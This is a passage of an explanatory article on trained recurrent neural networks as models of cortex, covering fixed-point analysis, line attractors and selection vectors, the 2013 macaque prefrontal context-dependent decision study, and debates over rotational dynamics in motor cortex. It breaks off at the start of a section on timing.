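# Recurrent networks as models of cortex: how they fared when checked against brains, and what that teaches about testing claims on AI mechanisms

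## How recurrent networks are trained on tasks and compared with brains

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a computer model whose simple units feed back on one another, so its state at each moment depends on both its earlier state and its current input. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Since about 2013, many have trained a network on a task that laboratory animals perform, analysed how the network solves it, and proposed that cortex solves it the same way. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes the analysis of trained networks' dynamics as a central method of computational neuroscience. It is harder to judge how much to believe such proposals. AI research faces the same problem, because people who work on mechanistic interpretability (explaining an AI model's behaviour by the computations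 of its internal parts) make similar claims.

The older way to model a brain circuit was to wire a network by hand to carry out a mechanism the modeller already had in mind. This works for simple functions. But single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to several things at once, such as the stimulus, the current rule and the coming choice. Units in hand-built models rarely do, because those models are designed to be simple. Training a network on a task can produce candidate models whose units have such mixed responses, but the modeller doesn't know in advance how these models work.

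### The equation, and what training changes

Most of these models are versions of one equation. In the notation used here, the standard form given by Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, is

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf r}{dt} = -\mathbf r + f\left(W\mathbf r + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf u + \mathbf b\right)$$

Here **r** is a list of N numbers, one per unit, each roughly representing the firing rate of a neuron. The entry in row *i*, column *j* of the matrix W is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and a negative entry means inhibition. The list **u** is the external input, which reaches the units through the weights W_in, and **b** is a constant added to each unit's drive. The function *f* limits each unit's total drive to a fixed range; a common choice is tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The term −**r** is a leak that makes a unit's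 activity decay to zero when it receives no drive, and the time constant τ sets how fast. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. Many modellers also add noise to the drive.

A computer solves the equation in small time steps Δt, adding (Δt/τ) times the right-hand side to **r** at each step. Recurrent networks in machine learning usually move from one discrete step to the next without modeling continuous time. Yang and Wang explain that neuroscientists use continuous time because two stimuli several seconds apart in an experiment should also be several seconds apart in the model; otherwise, comparing the model with neural activity over time means little. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) uses networks that are tiny by AI standards, with 64 tanh units and τ = 100 milliseconds. It trains ten copies on each of five decision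 tasks, starting each copy from different random weights and training it for three million trials.

In a classic decision task, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the overall direction. A network trained on this task receives a noisy stream of numbers that is positive on average for one direction and negative for the other. The correct output at the end of the trial is +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one.

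Recurrent networks are usually trained by backpropagation through time. The computer runs a trial forward and treats each time step as one layer of a deep network, with the same connections W between each layer and the next. It then works backwards from the error at the end, computing how much a slight change in the activity at each earlier step would have changed the loss. For units with a linear response, each backward step multiplies the error signal by the transpose of W. Over a long trial, this repeated multiplication can make the signal grow or shrink exponentially, which for a long time made recurrent networks hard to train. The computer uses the sensitivities from the backward pass to calculate how the loss depends on each weight, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of trials.

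Training adjusts W, the input and output weights, and the biases. The modeller chooses everything else, including the number of units, τ, *f*, the noise, the starting weights, the learning rate, and any penalty on large weights. Yang and Wang ask that scientific conclusions not depend heavily on these choices, and that authors document any heavy dependence.

The loss depends only on a network's output, not its internal activity, so training determines which function the network performs but not how it performs it. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) starts from this point. Networks with quite different weights can do a task equally well, which researchers call solution degeneracy.

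The training procedure is also not a theory of how animals learn. *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) argues that the procedure would require error signals to travel backwards in time, which is impossible in physical tissue. The relevant comparison is between the finished network and the trained animal.

### Fixed points, and a memory of one bit

The activity of N units at any moment is a point in a space with N axes, called the state space, and a trial is a path through it. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. An arrow at every point of that plane shows where the pendulum would go next, so a single picture describes its whole behaviour. A network has the same kind of picture with more axes. If the input stays constant,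 the equation assigns a velocity F(**r**) to every state **r**.

A fixed point is a state where that velocity is zero. It is stable if the activity returns to it after a small push in any direction, and unstable if a small push in some direction makes the activity move farther away. A saddle is an unstable point that attracts along some directions and repels along others.

The one-bit memory task shows how such points are useful. The input consists of occasional brief pulses, each positive or negative, and the output must match the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrives. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses the task to distinguish the computation (which inputs must lead to which outputs), the algorithm (the dynamics that produce this mapping) and the implementation (the neural activity that carries those dynamics).

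One unit is enough to do it. Let the unit excite itself with weight 2:

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \tanh(2r + u)$$

With no input, the right-hand side is zero at r ≈ −0.96, r = 0 and r ≈ +0.96. A small disturbance shrinks near the outer two points because it changes the leak more than the self-excitation. Near zero it changes the self-excitation more, so it grows. The outer points are therefore the two memories, and zero is the boundary between them.

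Suppose the unit sits at −0.96 and a pulse of u = 1 arrives. While the pulse lasts, the lower resting point does not exist, so the activity climbs. If the pulse lasts longer than about 2.2τ, the activity passes zero before the pulse ends, then continues to +0.96 on its own. If the pulse is shorter, the activity is still negative when it ends and returns to −0.96, leaving the memory unchanged. A pulse weaker than about 0.53 never flips the unit, however long it lasts.

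Linearisation is the tool that makes the same reasoning possible with hundreds of units. Close to a fixed point **r**\*, a small displacement δ obeys an approximately linear equation,

$$\frac{d\boldsymbol\delta}{dt} \approx M\boldsymbol\delta, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(-I + DW\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of *f* for each unit at that point. The eigenvectors of M are the directions along which a displacement keeps its direction and only grows or shrinks (pairs of complex ones give rotations). The eigenvalues give the rates, and a positive real part means growth. For the single unit, M is just a number: +1/τ at zero and about −0.83/τ at the two memories. The approximation is local, and Vyas and colleagues show a simple oscillator in which it works well near each of three fixed points and fails on the paths that run farther out.

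Finding the fixed points of a large network takes some craft. Letting the network run finds the stable ones, and running it backwards in time finds the ones that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's solution was to define

$$q(\mathbf r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|F(\mathbf r)\right|^2$$

which is zero exactly at the fixed points, and to have a computer walk downhill on q from many starting states, picked from the paths the network follows when it does its task.

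They tried this on a 1,000-unit network with a three-bit version of the memory task. They trained it with a method that changes only the output weights, which in that design feed back into the network. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and most of the others were saddles between memories, with a single unstable direction. To check that the network used the saddles, they raised the strength of one pulse in steps from 0 to 1. The network's path came closer to the saddle with each step until it crossed to the other memory, much as in the one-unit example. The network also had features no designer would have included, such as more than one saddle between some pairs of memories and two fixed points with four unstable directions and no obvious use.

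Sussillo and Barak also looked for slow points, where q is small but not zero. They trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses, which required holding two graded values. The textbook solution is a plane of stable states. Training produced a sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. The network drifted along the sheet so slowly that they simulated 1,000 seconds to map the drift, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal run. They then built a set of linear systems, one for each slow point, and compared its responses to new pulses with the network's. The mean squared errors were 0.074 for shifting the older value and 0.0067 for storing the new one. This is a real test of the explanation, because a wrong account of the dynamics would not be expected to reproduce the network's responses. However, the tasks were deliberately simple, as Sussillo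 and Barak acknowledge.

### Adding up evidence along a line

Two stable states can hold a yes or a no, but judging the drifting dots requires a graded running total, because each moment's evidence is unreliable and is best added up. The total has to hold steady between pieces of evidence, so every possible value needs its own stable state. Packed closely together, these states form a line attractor, where activity stays still anywhere on the line and returns to the line if pushed off it. An exact line requires fine tuning, and Vyas and colleagues note that any mistuning makes the network worse at adding up evidence. Trained networks usually have a row of slow points instead, where activity changes slowly enough to hold the total well enough for the length of a trial.

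How far does one pulse of evidence move the total? The answer takes a few lines of algebra, set out by Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. Start at a point on the line and measure the state **r** from there, so that near it d**r**/dt = M**r**. Put the eigenvectors of M side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and describe the state by the coordinates

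$$\mathbf e = V^{-1}\mathbf r, \qquad e_j(t) = e_j(0)\,e^{\lambda_j t}$$

Each of these coordinates changes independently of the others, at its own rate λ_j. For a line attractor, one eigenvalue, λ₀, is zero, and its eigenvector **v**₀ points along the line. All other eigenvalues have negative real parts.

Now a brief input pulse kicks the state from the starting point to **r**(0) = **i**. The coordinates just after the kick are V⁻¹**i**. All of them decay to zero except e₀, which keeps its initial value for good. That value is the top row of V⁻¹ multiplied into **i**. Call this row the selection vector, **s**. When the activity has settled, the state has moved by

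$$(\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf i)\,\mathbf v_0$$

so the number **s**·**i** is the pulse's lasting effect. As long as the linear picture holds, a series of pulses adds up to the sum of their **s**·**i**, which is the running total the task calls for.

In general, the selection vector **s** does not point along the line. The recurrent connections keep moving the state after a pulse, so the pulse's initial effect is a poor guide to its final effect. Take a system with two units in which the line is the horizontal axis, and let dr₁/dt = −r₂ and dr₂/dt = −r₂. The selection vector is then **s** = (1, −1). A pulse **i** = (0, 1) pushes the state perpendicular to the line, but the state comes to rest one unit to the left of where it began, because **s**·**i** = −1. After a pulse (1, 1), for which **s**·**i** = 0, the state first moves to the right and then returns to where it began.

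There are therefore two ways to make an input count in one situation but not in another. Input modulation changes the input vector **i**, while selection vector modulation changes the recurrent dynamics and, with them, **s**. The term "selection vector" became prominent through *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), which describes one found in a network trained to model monkey recordings.

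### From a trained network to a claim about cortex

Researchers usually train the network until it performs the task about as well as the animal, then search for fixed and slow points and linearise the dynamics around them. They describe a mechanism in those terms, such as "the network adds up evidence along a line, and context turns the selection vector", and then compare it with the neural recordings.

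No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers usually compare the network and the brain along a few axes that have a meaning in the task. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the method. Researchers fit each neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of task variables, such as the animal's choice and the strength of the evidence. The weights for choice across all neurons, scaled to length one, define a direction in state space called the choice axis. The other variables' axes are found the same way. Projecting the population's activity onto two or three of these axes reduces hundreds of firing rates to a path that can be drawn on paper. Researchers then repeat the procedure on the network's units and compare the two sets of paths by eye or with a similarity score.

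The task itself guarantees part of the resemblance between network and brain. Any system that decides by adding up evidence must have some activity that varies with the total, so its paths will spread out along a choice axis whatever the underlying mechanism. The projection also discards all activity off the chosen axes. A match is informative only where it goes beyond what the task guarantees, and published comparisons do not always make it easy to tell how far it does.

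The task-trained networks discussed so far learn only the task, and researchers compare them with neural recordings afterwards. Data-driven models are instead trained to reproduce the recordings, in the hope that their dynamics will then match the brain's. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) makes the same distinction in work on movement. The distinction affects how to interpret a model's resemblance to cortex, because task-trained networks are not trained to produce it and data-driven models are. For a data-driven model, the open question is whether it reproduces the activity through the right dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues warn that even a near-perfect reconstruction does not imply this. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that two models with different mechanisms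 fitted monkey data equally well.

### What a match can mean

When a paper reports that a trained network "matches" the brain, it may be supporting any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the network behaves like the animal. Good performance is not enough to establish even this, because animals make characteristic mistakes, and a network trained to be as accurate as possible may make different ones or hardly any. *Setting up for failure* (2025) examines a visual memory task in which subjects sometimes commit swap errors, reporting an item they saw but were not asked about. Networks trained to reproduce the full spread of responses, including errors, also predicted qualitative features of recordings from macaques, while networks trained for the best possible performance did not.

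Another claim is that the network's activity resembles neural activity. Yang and Wang list several levels of comparison: the responses of single units, what a decoder can read out from the population, the paths through state space, and the reaction to a disturbance. A network that matches the brain at one level may not match it at another. Bayones and colleagues judge a model mainly by whether it reproduces the geometry and timescales of the recorded populations as well as the behaviour. That is a sensible standard for a model of activity, but meeting it does not establish the claim that most readers care about.

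The hardest claim to establish is that the network and the brain work by the same mechanism, and the two-unit system from above shows why. The pulse (0, 1) moves the total by −1. Suppose that in some other context it should have no effect. This can be achieved by changing the input to (1, 1), or by keeping the input and changing the connections so that **s** becomes (1, 0). Either way the final effect is zero, and behaviour that depends on the settled state is identical. The two mechanisms differ only in the brief path back to the line, which a coarse average over many trials can easily blur, and a recording shows neither **s** nor the connections directly.

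The same problem arises with real data. Pagan and colleagues found that networks with quite different mixtures of input modulation and selection vector modulation produced projected paths qualitatively like the recorded ones, though ordinary training mostly produced networks from a small part of the possible range. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* follows their analysis and starts from the premise that the existing recordings were not enough to distinguish the two mechanisms.

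## Resemblance to recordings: the prefrontal cortex study of 2013

The recordings come from a study of two macaque monkeys, which Mante and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2013. Pagan and colleagues note that the study's proposal about how cortex selects evidence became influential.

### One display, two questions

The monkeys, A and F, watched a cloud of drifting dots like the one in the classic task, except that the dots were red and green, with one colour in the majority. The shape and colour of the mark on which the monkey fixed its gaze indicated whether motion or colour counted on that trial. In the motion context, the monkey earned a reward for looking at the target on the side towards which the dots moved, and in the colour context, for looking at the target that matched the main colour. The same display could therefore require opposite responses. For example, if most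 dots were green and drifted left, and the green target was on the right, the monkey had to look left in the motion context and right in the colour context.

The dots stayed on for 0.75 seconds, and the monkey then had to wait 0.3 to 1.5 seconds before responding. Motion had three strengths in each of two directions, and colour had three strengths for each of two colours. This gave 36 displays, or 72 conditions across the two contexts. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials over 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 over 60. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

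During the task, the team recorded neural activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and start eye movements. The analysis used 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each combining the spikes of several neighbouring neurons.

The study tested a common idea about attention, that the prefrontal cortex sends signals back to the sensory areas, which weaken irrelevant evidence before it reaches the circuits that make the decision. If so, motion should have little effect on frontal activity when the monkey is judging colour.

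### Targeted dimensionality reduction

Single neurons could not answer the question, because most of them responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. The team therefore developed targeted dimensionality reduction to estimate one direction in state space for each task variable. The method first uses the kind of regression described earlier to relate each unit's activity to the choice, the context and the signed strengths of the motion and colour evidence. Each variable's coefficients across all the units form its direction.

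Noise in the recordings makes the estimates of these directions less accurate. To reduce its effect, the team averaged the responses within each condition, found the 12 directions along which the averages varied most (their leading principal components), and kept only the part of each coefficient list that lay in the space they span. The team then made the four directions perpendicular to one another, so that movement along one does not automatically count as movement along another.

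The resulting paths are reliable. When the team split the trials at random into two halves, the paths from one half explained on average 94% of the variance in the other. Disagreements about the study have been over what the paths mean.

### Why the data seemed to rule out early filtering

While the dots were on, the population's activity moved steadily along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also swung away from that axis along the motion axis, further for stronger motion and in opposite directions for the two directions of motion. In monkey A, colour had the same effect along the colour axis. By the time the dots disappeared, the swings had died away, but the position on the choice axis remained. Mante and colleagues interpreted that position as the accumulated evidence and the swings as the momentary evidence. Error trials fit this interpretation, because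 the momentary evidence on those trials pointed weakly towards the target that the monkey wrongly chose.

The swings were of similar size whether or not the feature was relevant. "We were quite surprised," Newsome, a co-author, said in an article on Neuroscience News. The irrelevant signal was somewhat smaller, but one comparison suggests that the reduction could not explain the behaviour. Strong motion in the colour context pushed activity further along the motion axis than medium motion did in the motion context, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the medium motion had a large one.

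The recordings were also evidence against two accounts other than early selection. In one, frontal cortex turns the motion axis towards the choice axis when motion matters and away from it when it does not. In the other, it turns the choice axis and leaves the motion axis alone. But the motion, colour and choice axes all pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts. The activity itself moved, following paths through separate regions for the two contexts, displaced from each other along the context axis. A push along the motion axis therefore affected the choice in one region but not in the other, although its angle to the choice axis was nearly the same in both.

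Evidence from sensory cortex supported the same conclusion. Two earlier studies with similar tasks had found that firing rates in the relevant sensory areas did not change consistently with context. The team also found no consistent change in its own recordings from monkey A's middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, though the paper does not show those data.

This is a good argument against a filter that removes most of the irrelevant signal, but it is weaker against a subtle one, because the size of a swing is a poor measure of how much usable evidence it contains. Suppose a pulse of evidence moves the activity by 10 units in directions that have no lasting effect on the total, and by 1 unit in the direction that does. Removing that 1 unit would abolish the pulse's influence on the choice but shorten the overall swing by only about half a per cent.

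The results also differed between the two monkeys. In monkey F, the coefficients for colour and choice were so strongly correlated across units (0.85) that the method could hardly separate the two axes. This is roughly what early selection predicts, although a weak colour signal also appeared on the separate colour axis in both contexts. Mante and colleagues concluded that they could neither accept nor reject early selection for colour in this animal, so their case against it rests on motion in both monkeys and colour in only one.

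### How the network selects

To look for a mechanism that could produce this pattern, the team then trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. Every unit could receive four inputs. Two were noisy streams of evidence, one for motion and one for colour. The other two indicated the context, with one set to 1 and the other to 0. As in the simpler dots task, the correct output at the end was +1 or −1, but here it depended only on the evidence that was relevant in that context.

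With the sensory inputs switched off and the context input left on, the team found two rows of fixed points in the trained network. One row existed only in the motion context and the other only in the colour context. Each row was an approximate line attractor, with stable points at its two ends that corresponded to the two choices.

To see how evidence moved the network's state along a line, the team started the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse immediately moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the activity then settled, it kept moving in the same direction in the motion context, but in the colour context it moved back, and the pulse had almost no lasting effect.

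An invented system with three axes (choice, motion and colour) reproduces this behaviour. Let the line attractor lie along the choice axis. A motion pulse moves the state by **i** = (0.5, 1, 0), and a colour pulse by (0.5, 0, 1). The selection vectors for the two contexts are

$$\mathbf s_{\text{motion context}} = (1,\ 0.5,\ -0.5), \qquad \mathbf s_{\text{colour context}} = (1,\ -0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The lasting effect of a pulse is **s**·**i**. For the motion pulse, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the motion context and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the colour context. For the colour pulse, these values are reversed. Just after a motion pulse, the state is at 0.5 on the choice axis in either context. It then drifts on to 1 in the motion context or back to 0 in the colour context.

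Because **s**·**r** does not decay near the line, the state can settle only by drifting perpendicular to the selection vector. In the trained network, the selection vector was aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every fixed point along the line. The linear approximation predicted the full network's responses to pulses well.

The context input turns the selection vector, even though the connections are the same in both contexts. This input is a constant drive that moves the activity to a different part of state space, where the units are at different points on their response curves. The linearised equation depends on the slopes of those curves as well as on the connections, so the same connections produce different dynamics. This would also explain why activity in the two contexts occupies separate regions, as it did in the monkeys.

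### How much the resemblance was worth

The network was trained without any neural recordings, yet the paths of its activity shared the main features of the monkeys' paths. In both, activity moved gradually along a choice axis, and momentary evidence pushed it sideways in proportion to the strength of the evidence. The axes kept their directions across contexts, irrelevant evidence could still be seen in the activity, and activity in the two contexts occupied separate regions.

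The task itself accounts for the movement along a choice axis, and some of the other similarities come from how the team set up the network. A context input that stays on throughout the trial makes activity in the two contexts likely to occupy separate regions of state space. Most importantly, the team fed both kinds of evidence into the network at full strength in both contexts. That was reasonable given what the recordings seemed to show, but it meant that the network could not have filtered its inputs upstream even if that were easier. The simulation showed that a single circuit can select evidence without an upstream filter and gave a precise account of how, but it did not independently test whether cortex works without one.

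The network also behaved slightly differently from the monkeys. It ignored irrelevant evidence completely, while that evidence had a small effect on the monkeys' choices. The team also set the noise in the network's inputs so that its accuracy on the relevant feature would roughly match the monkeys' accuracy.

Because the network's true directions were known, it could be used to check targeted dimensionality reduction. The choice axis found by regression was close to the line attractor in both contexts. For motion, the regression recovered the true input direction when it used data from the colour context alone, but with data from the motion context it found a direction that leaned heavily towards the line attractor. This makes sense because relevant motion evidence and the running total rise together, which makes them hard to separate by regression. Making the axes perpendicular removes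 much of this overlap, but it also means that an axis labelled "motion" is partly a product of the procedure.

Mante and colleagues reported one marked mismatch. In the monkeys, the swings along the motion and colour axes faded before the dots disappeared, but in the network they lasted as long as the input did. The researchers suggested that the brain reduces sensory input to this area once it has reached a decision.

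A later analysis of the same recordings gives a different picture. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, allowed each task variable to have several directions instead of one. Their model writes the activity in a condition, as a table of units by times, as

$$Y = \sum_p x_p W_p S_p + \text{noise}$$

where *x_p* is the value of variable *p*, the columns of *W_p* are its directions, and the rows of *S_p* show how strongly the population uses each direction over time. A statistical criterion that penalises extra directions decides how many to keep. Every variable needed at least two, and in monkey A at least three.

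In this analysis, the motion signal persists. It first grows along a direction close to the 2013 axis, then rotates into others, where a single fixed axis misses it. The 2013 study had checked for such a shift by estimating the axes separately at each moment and had found little difference, so the two analyses disagree. The richer model has the advantage of picking up a stronger signal at nearly all times. In monkey F, though, colour again behaved differently and showed no obvious rotation. Aoi and colleagues consider the 2013 mechanism consistent with the early, straight part of the paths, but find that it cannot by itself readily explain the later rotations.

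Mante and colleagues attributed some smaller differences to imperfect evidence accumulation, and trained two further networks to show how these might arise. One was trained to reproduce a running total with a built-in urgency signal, which pushes the decision along as time passes. It developed a single stable point in each context and a curve of slow points along which activity drifted. The other was trained only on strong evidence, without internal noise, so the task required little accumulation. It developed a saddle point instead of a line attractor. In both networks, a selection vector that changed with context still picked out the relevant input. These results give some support to the selection mechanism, because it survived a change in the training, but they are a reason for caution about the line attractor, whose presence depended on training details that researchers cannot determine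 from a monkey.

The comparison between network and brain was also loose. The team judged the match by eye, along a few axes. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues later called it "only qualitative" because the networks did not capture the varied responses of individual neurons. The axes were not quite the same either, since the paper's main plots of the network use directions calculated from the network's connections, while the monkeys' axes came from regression.

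The recordings have a more basic limitation, because the team recorded most units in separate sessions and combined their averages into one artificial population. These averages can show where activity tends to go in each condition, but not how the whole population moved on any one trial. The selection vector describes how activity settles after it is disturbed, and the team identified it in the network by giving isolated pulses. The monkeys saw a continuous, noisy stimulus, and the team did not disturb their cortical activity to see how it settled.

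The selection vector is therefore strictly a property of the network. The argument that it also exists in cortex is that the two sets of paths look alike and the obvious alternatives seemed to fail. The analysis of the network was also incomplete, as Pagan and colleagues later showed that the form of linearisation used in 2013 could not have revealed input modulation in it. The 2013 paper was fairly careful and allowed that the brain may use several selection mechanisms. Newsome was also careful in a talk at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society in April 2013, where he said the question now was whether the brain really works this way, "because we don't know" (lmunoz, 2013).

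## Resemblance to recordings: movement, timing and many tasks at once

The best-known match outside prefrontal cortex comes from motor cortex, which sends movement commands towards the spinal cord. The researchers went further than the 2013 study by comparing the recordings with two kinds of network that performed equally well, and they found that only one kind resembled the brain.

### Rotations in motor cortex

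During a reach, a neuron's firing rate in motor cortex may rise and fall several times, often resembling neither the hand's movement nor any muscle's activity. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues proposed that these patterns are easier to understand by looking at the whole population of neurons together. The population settles into a starting state while the monkey prepares a reach, and that state begins to rotate around the time the movement starts, in the same direction for every reach.

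Two neurons are enough for a rotation. If one fires as a sine wave and the other as a cosine, the point that represents them goes round in a circle, and its velocity is always at right angles to its position. The usual method for finding such structure, jPCA, reduces the recordings to a handful of principal components, **x**, and looks for the matrix that best satisfies

$$\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt} \approx M_{\text{skew}}\,\mathbf x, \qquad M_{\text{skew}}^{\mathsf T} = -M_{\text{skew}}$$

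The condition on the right rules out growth and decay, leaving only rotation. R², the share of the changes in activity that the equation explains, measures how rotational the population's dynamics are.

In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution* (2015), Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues asked why activity in motor cortex would rotate when many other dynamics could drive the muscles. Two monkeys made 27 different reaches, some straight and some curving around barriers. The team recorded 161 units in the motor and premotor cortex of one monkey and 307 in the other, along with the electrical activity of the main upper-arm muscles. They then trained 300-unit networks to output the muscle activity. Before each simulated reach, a network received a "hold" signal and six constant inputs that identified the reach. After these inputs switched off, the network had to generate the whole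 muscle pattern by itself.

The network was not trained on neural activity during movement. But its six inputs came from the monkeys' preparatory activity, so the data supplied part of the resemblance before the movement started.

For each monkey, the team trained one network with regularisation, meaning extra penalties in the loss, and one without. One penalty kept the input and output weights small, and another kept firing rates low. The third, which was new, acted on the dynamics. In the linearised equation given earlier, M = (−I + DW)/τ, the recurrent term DW allows some patterns to outlast the leak or oscillate. The new penalty grows with the size of DW along the network's paths, so training tends to keep only the lasting patterns needed to produce the muscle activity.

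The two networks reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with an error of 7% for monkey J and 3% for monkey N, but their internal activity was very different. In monkey J, pure rotation explained 60% of the changes in neural activity, compared with 61% in the regularised network and 35% in the unregularised one. The three main frequencies were 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 hertz in the monkey and 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9 hertz in the regularised network. The unregularised network's frequencies were roughly half the monkey's.

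The team also used canonical correlation analysis, which reweights the units of two systems to find the patterns they share. Averaged over the first ten patterns, the regularised network's correlation with the recordings was 0.74. The alternatives, including an untrained random network given the right inputs, scored between 0.49 and 0.59. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means very little on this measure. Readers can easily forget this when a paper reports only the score of its preferred model.

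In the regularised network, removing the inputs left a single fixed point. The state moved towards it and circled around it on all 27 reaches, with a different phase and size for each reach. The unregularised network had very many approximate fixed points, and its dynamics had no such simple description.

This comparison is flawed because the unregularised network also began training with larger random weights. In a second experiment that avoids this flaw, the team started networks with complicated dynamics, trained them with the penalties on, and saved copies along the way. The muscle error fell quickly and then rose very slightly over the second half of training, while the similarity to the recordings kept increasing. Since performance had stopped improving, the resemblance came from the pressure towards simplicity. Regularised networks also coped better with noisy inputs and damaged connections,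 which is a reason a brain might favour such a solution, though it doesn't show that cortex acquired its dynamics that way.

The comparison was not completely independent of the recordings. The researchers set the penalty strengths by hand, and they stopped reducing the muscle error partly because further training did not make the networks more like the neural data.

Later work on a different movement, cycling, supports the match. *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* compares the motor cortex of monkeys cycling at different speeds with networks trained to produce the muscle activity of cycling. The networks' solutions had a consistent form and avoided "tangling", in which two nearby states lead in very different directions. Motor cortex shared this organisation, and the networks accounted for single neurons better than muscle activity did.

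### What else makes a population rotate

Neurons firing in sequence can be enough to produce a rotation. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed Churchland's data from 218 neurons and 108 reaching conditions. When they sorted the neurons by when their firing peaked, they saw a wave of activity run through the population in roughly the same order whatever the reach. They then simulated 218 neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each had a single bump of activity, of random height, one millisecond later than the neuron before it. jPCA found rotations when the start of the wave varied somewhat, but not when all the simulated neurons peaked together.

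By default, jPCA first subtracts each neuron's average response across conditions. With that setting, a sequence that was the same in every condition produced only noise, and circles appeared only once Lebedev and colleagues shifted the wave in some conditions. They treat this as a technical fault to correct, but it can also be seen as a strength of the method, because a shared sequence alone is not enough to produce circles. Sussillo and colleagues, however, left out the subtraction so that they could compare the rotations with the network's fixed-point dynamics. Lebedev's simulated sequences did produce circles without the subtraction, so a shared sequence may account for some of the 60% in the 2015 study.

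Other work has extended the objection. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports strong rotations in a network that chose between colour and motion and did not control muscles, and describes them as a by-product of units firing in sequence. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that travelling waves produce the sequence. But a dynamical system that rotates will also make neurons fire in sequence, so finding a sequence does not rule out such a system. The objection does show that rotations alone cannot identify what makes the neurons fire in order.

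A statistical control can test the narrower worry that rotations follow automatically from simpler features such as smooth firing and broad tuning. Elsayed and Cunningham, in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), built artificial data with the same correlations across times, neurons and conditions as the real data, but otherwise as random as possible. If the artificial data rotate as strongly as the recordings, the simpler features are enough to explain the rotation. Critics often cite this paper, but the motor cortex recordings rotated more strongly than the artificial data. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It treats recordings as a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times and measures along which side the table has the simplest structure. In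 idealised linear models, responses that follow an external variable are simplest across neurons, and responses generated by internal dynamics are simplest across conditions. All the visual cortex datasets were simplest across neurons, and all the motor cortex datasets were simplest across conditions.

Even a real dynamical pattern in motor cortex might not originate there. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained recurrent networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received continuous feedback about joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity, delayed by 50 milliseconds. On a reaching task, a purely rotational model fit the networks' activity with an R² of 0.70. Networks trained without recurrent connections also learned to reach, and their activity still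 rotated, with an R² of 0.46.

The arm's motion explains this. During a reach, velocity changes before position does, so plotting one against the other gives a loop, and a network that only passes these signals on will trace a loop too. When the task was to follow a target at constant speed, which disrupts that timing, R² fell to 0.13 in networks with and without recurrent connections. In monkeys resisting a sudden push on the arm, R² was 0.41 for 553 motor cortex neurons and 0.49 for 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal areas, which receive information about the body. Both values exceeded those of artificial data built by Elsayed and Cunningham's method. Passing that control therefore shows that the rotation is more than a by-product of simpler statistics, but it is not evidence of where the rotation arises.

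The timing gives defenders of the original account a good reply. Complex activity in motor cortex begins 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, when there is no movement to sense. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture this. Activity in their networks without recurrent connections also rotated more slowly during reaches, at 1.4 hertz compared with 2.1. *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* describes a tracking task in which changing the feedback delay altered the small corrective movements but not the rotations in monkey motor cortex. That suggests an internal source, although the researchers interpret the rotations as part of a feedback controller, which uses them to estimate the current state of the movement.

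The 2015 paper claims less than many of the papers that cite it. It presents its networks as models of dynamics rather than of cortical wiring, and leaves open whether the loop that sustains the rotations lies within cortex, runs through other brain areas or passes through the senses. Kalidindi's results are compatible with that position, but they weaken the common stronger claim that connections within motor cortex generate the rotations largely on their own. Deciding whether they do requires experiments that stimulate or silence motor cortex.

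### Timing: controlling the speed of a path

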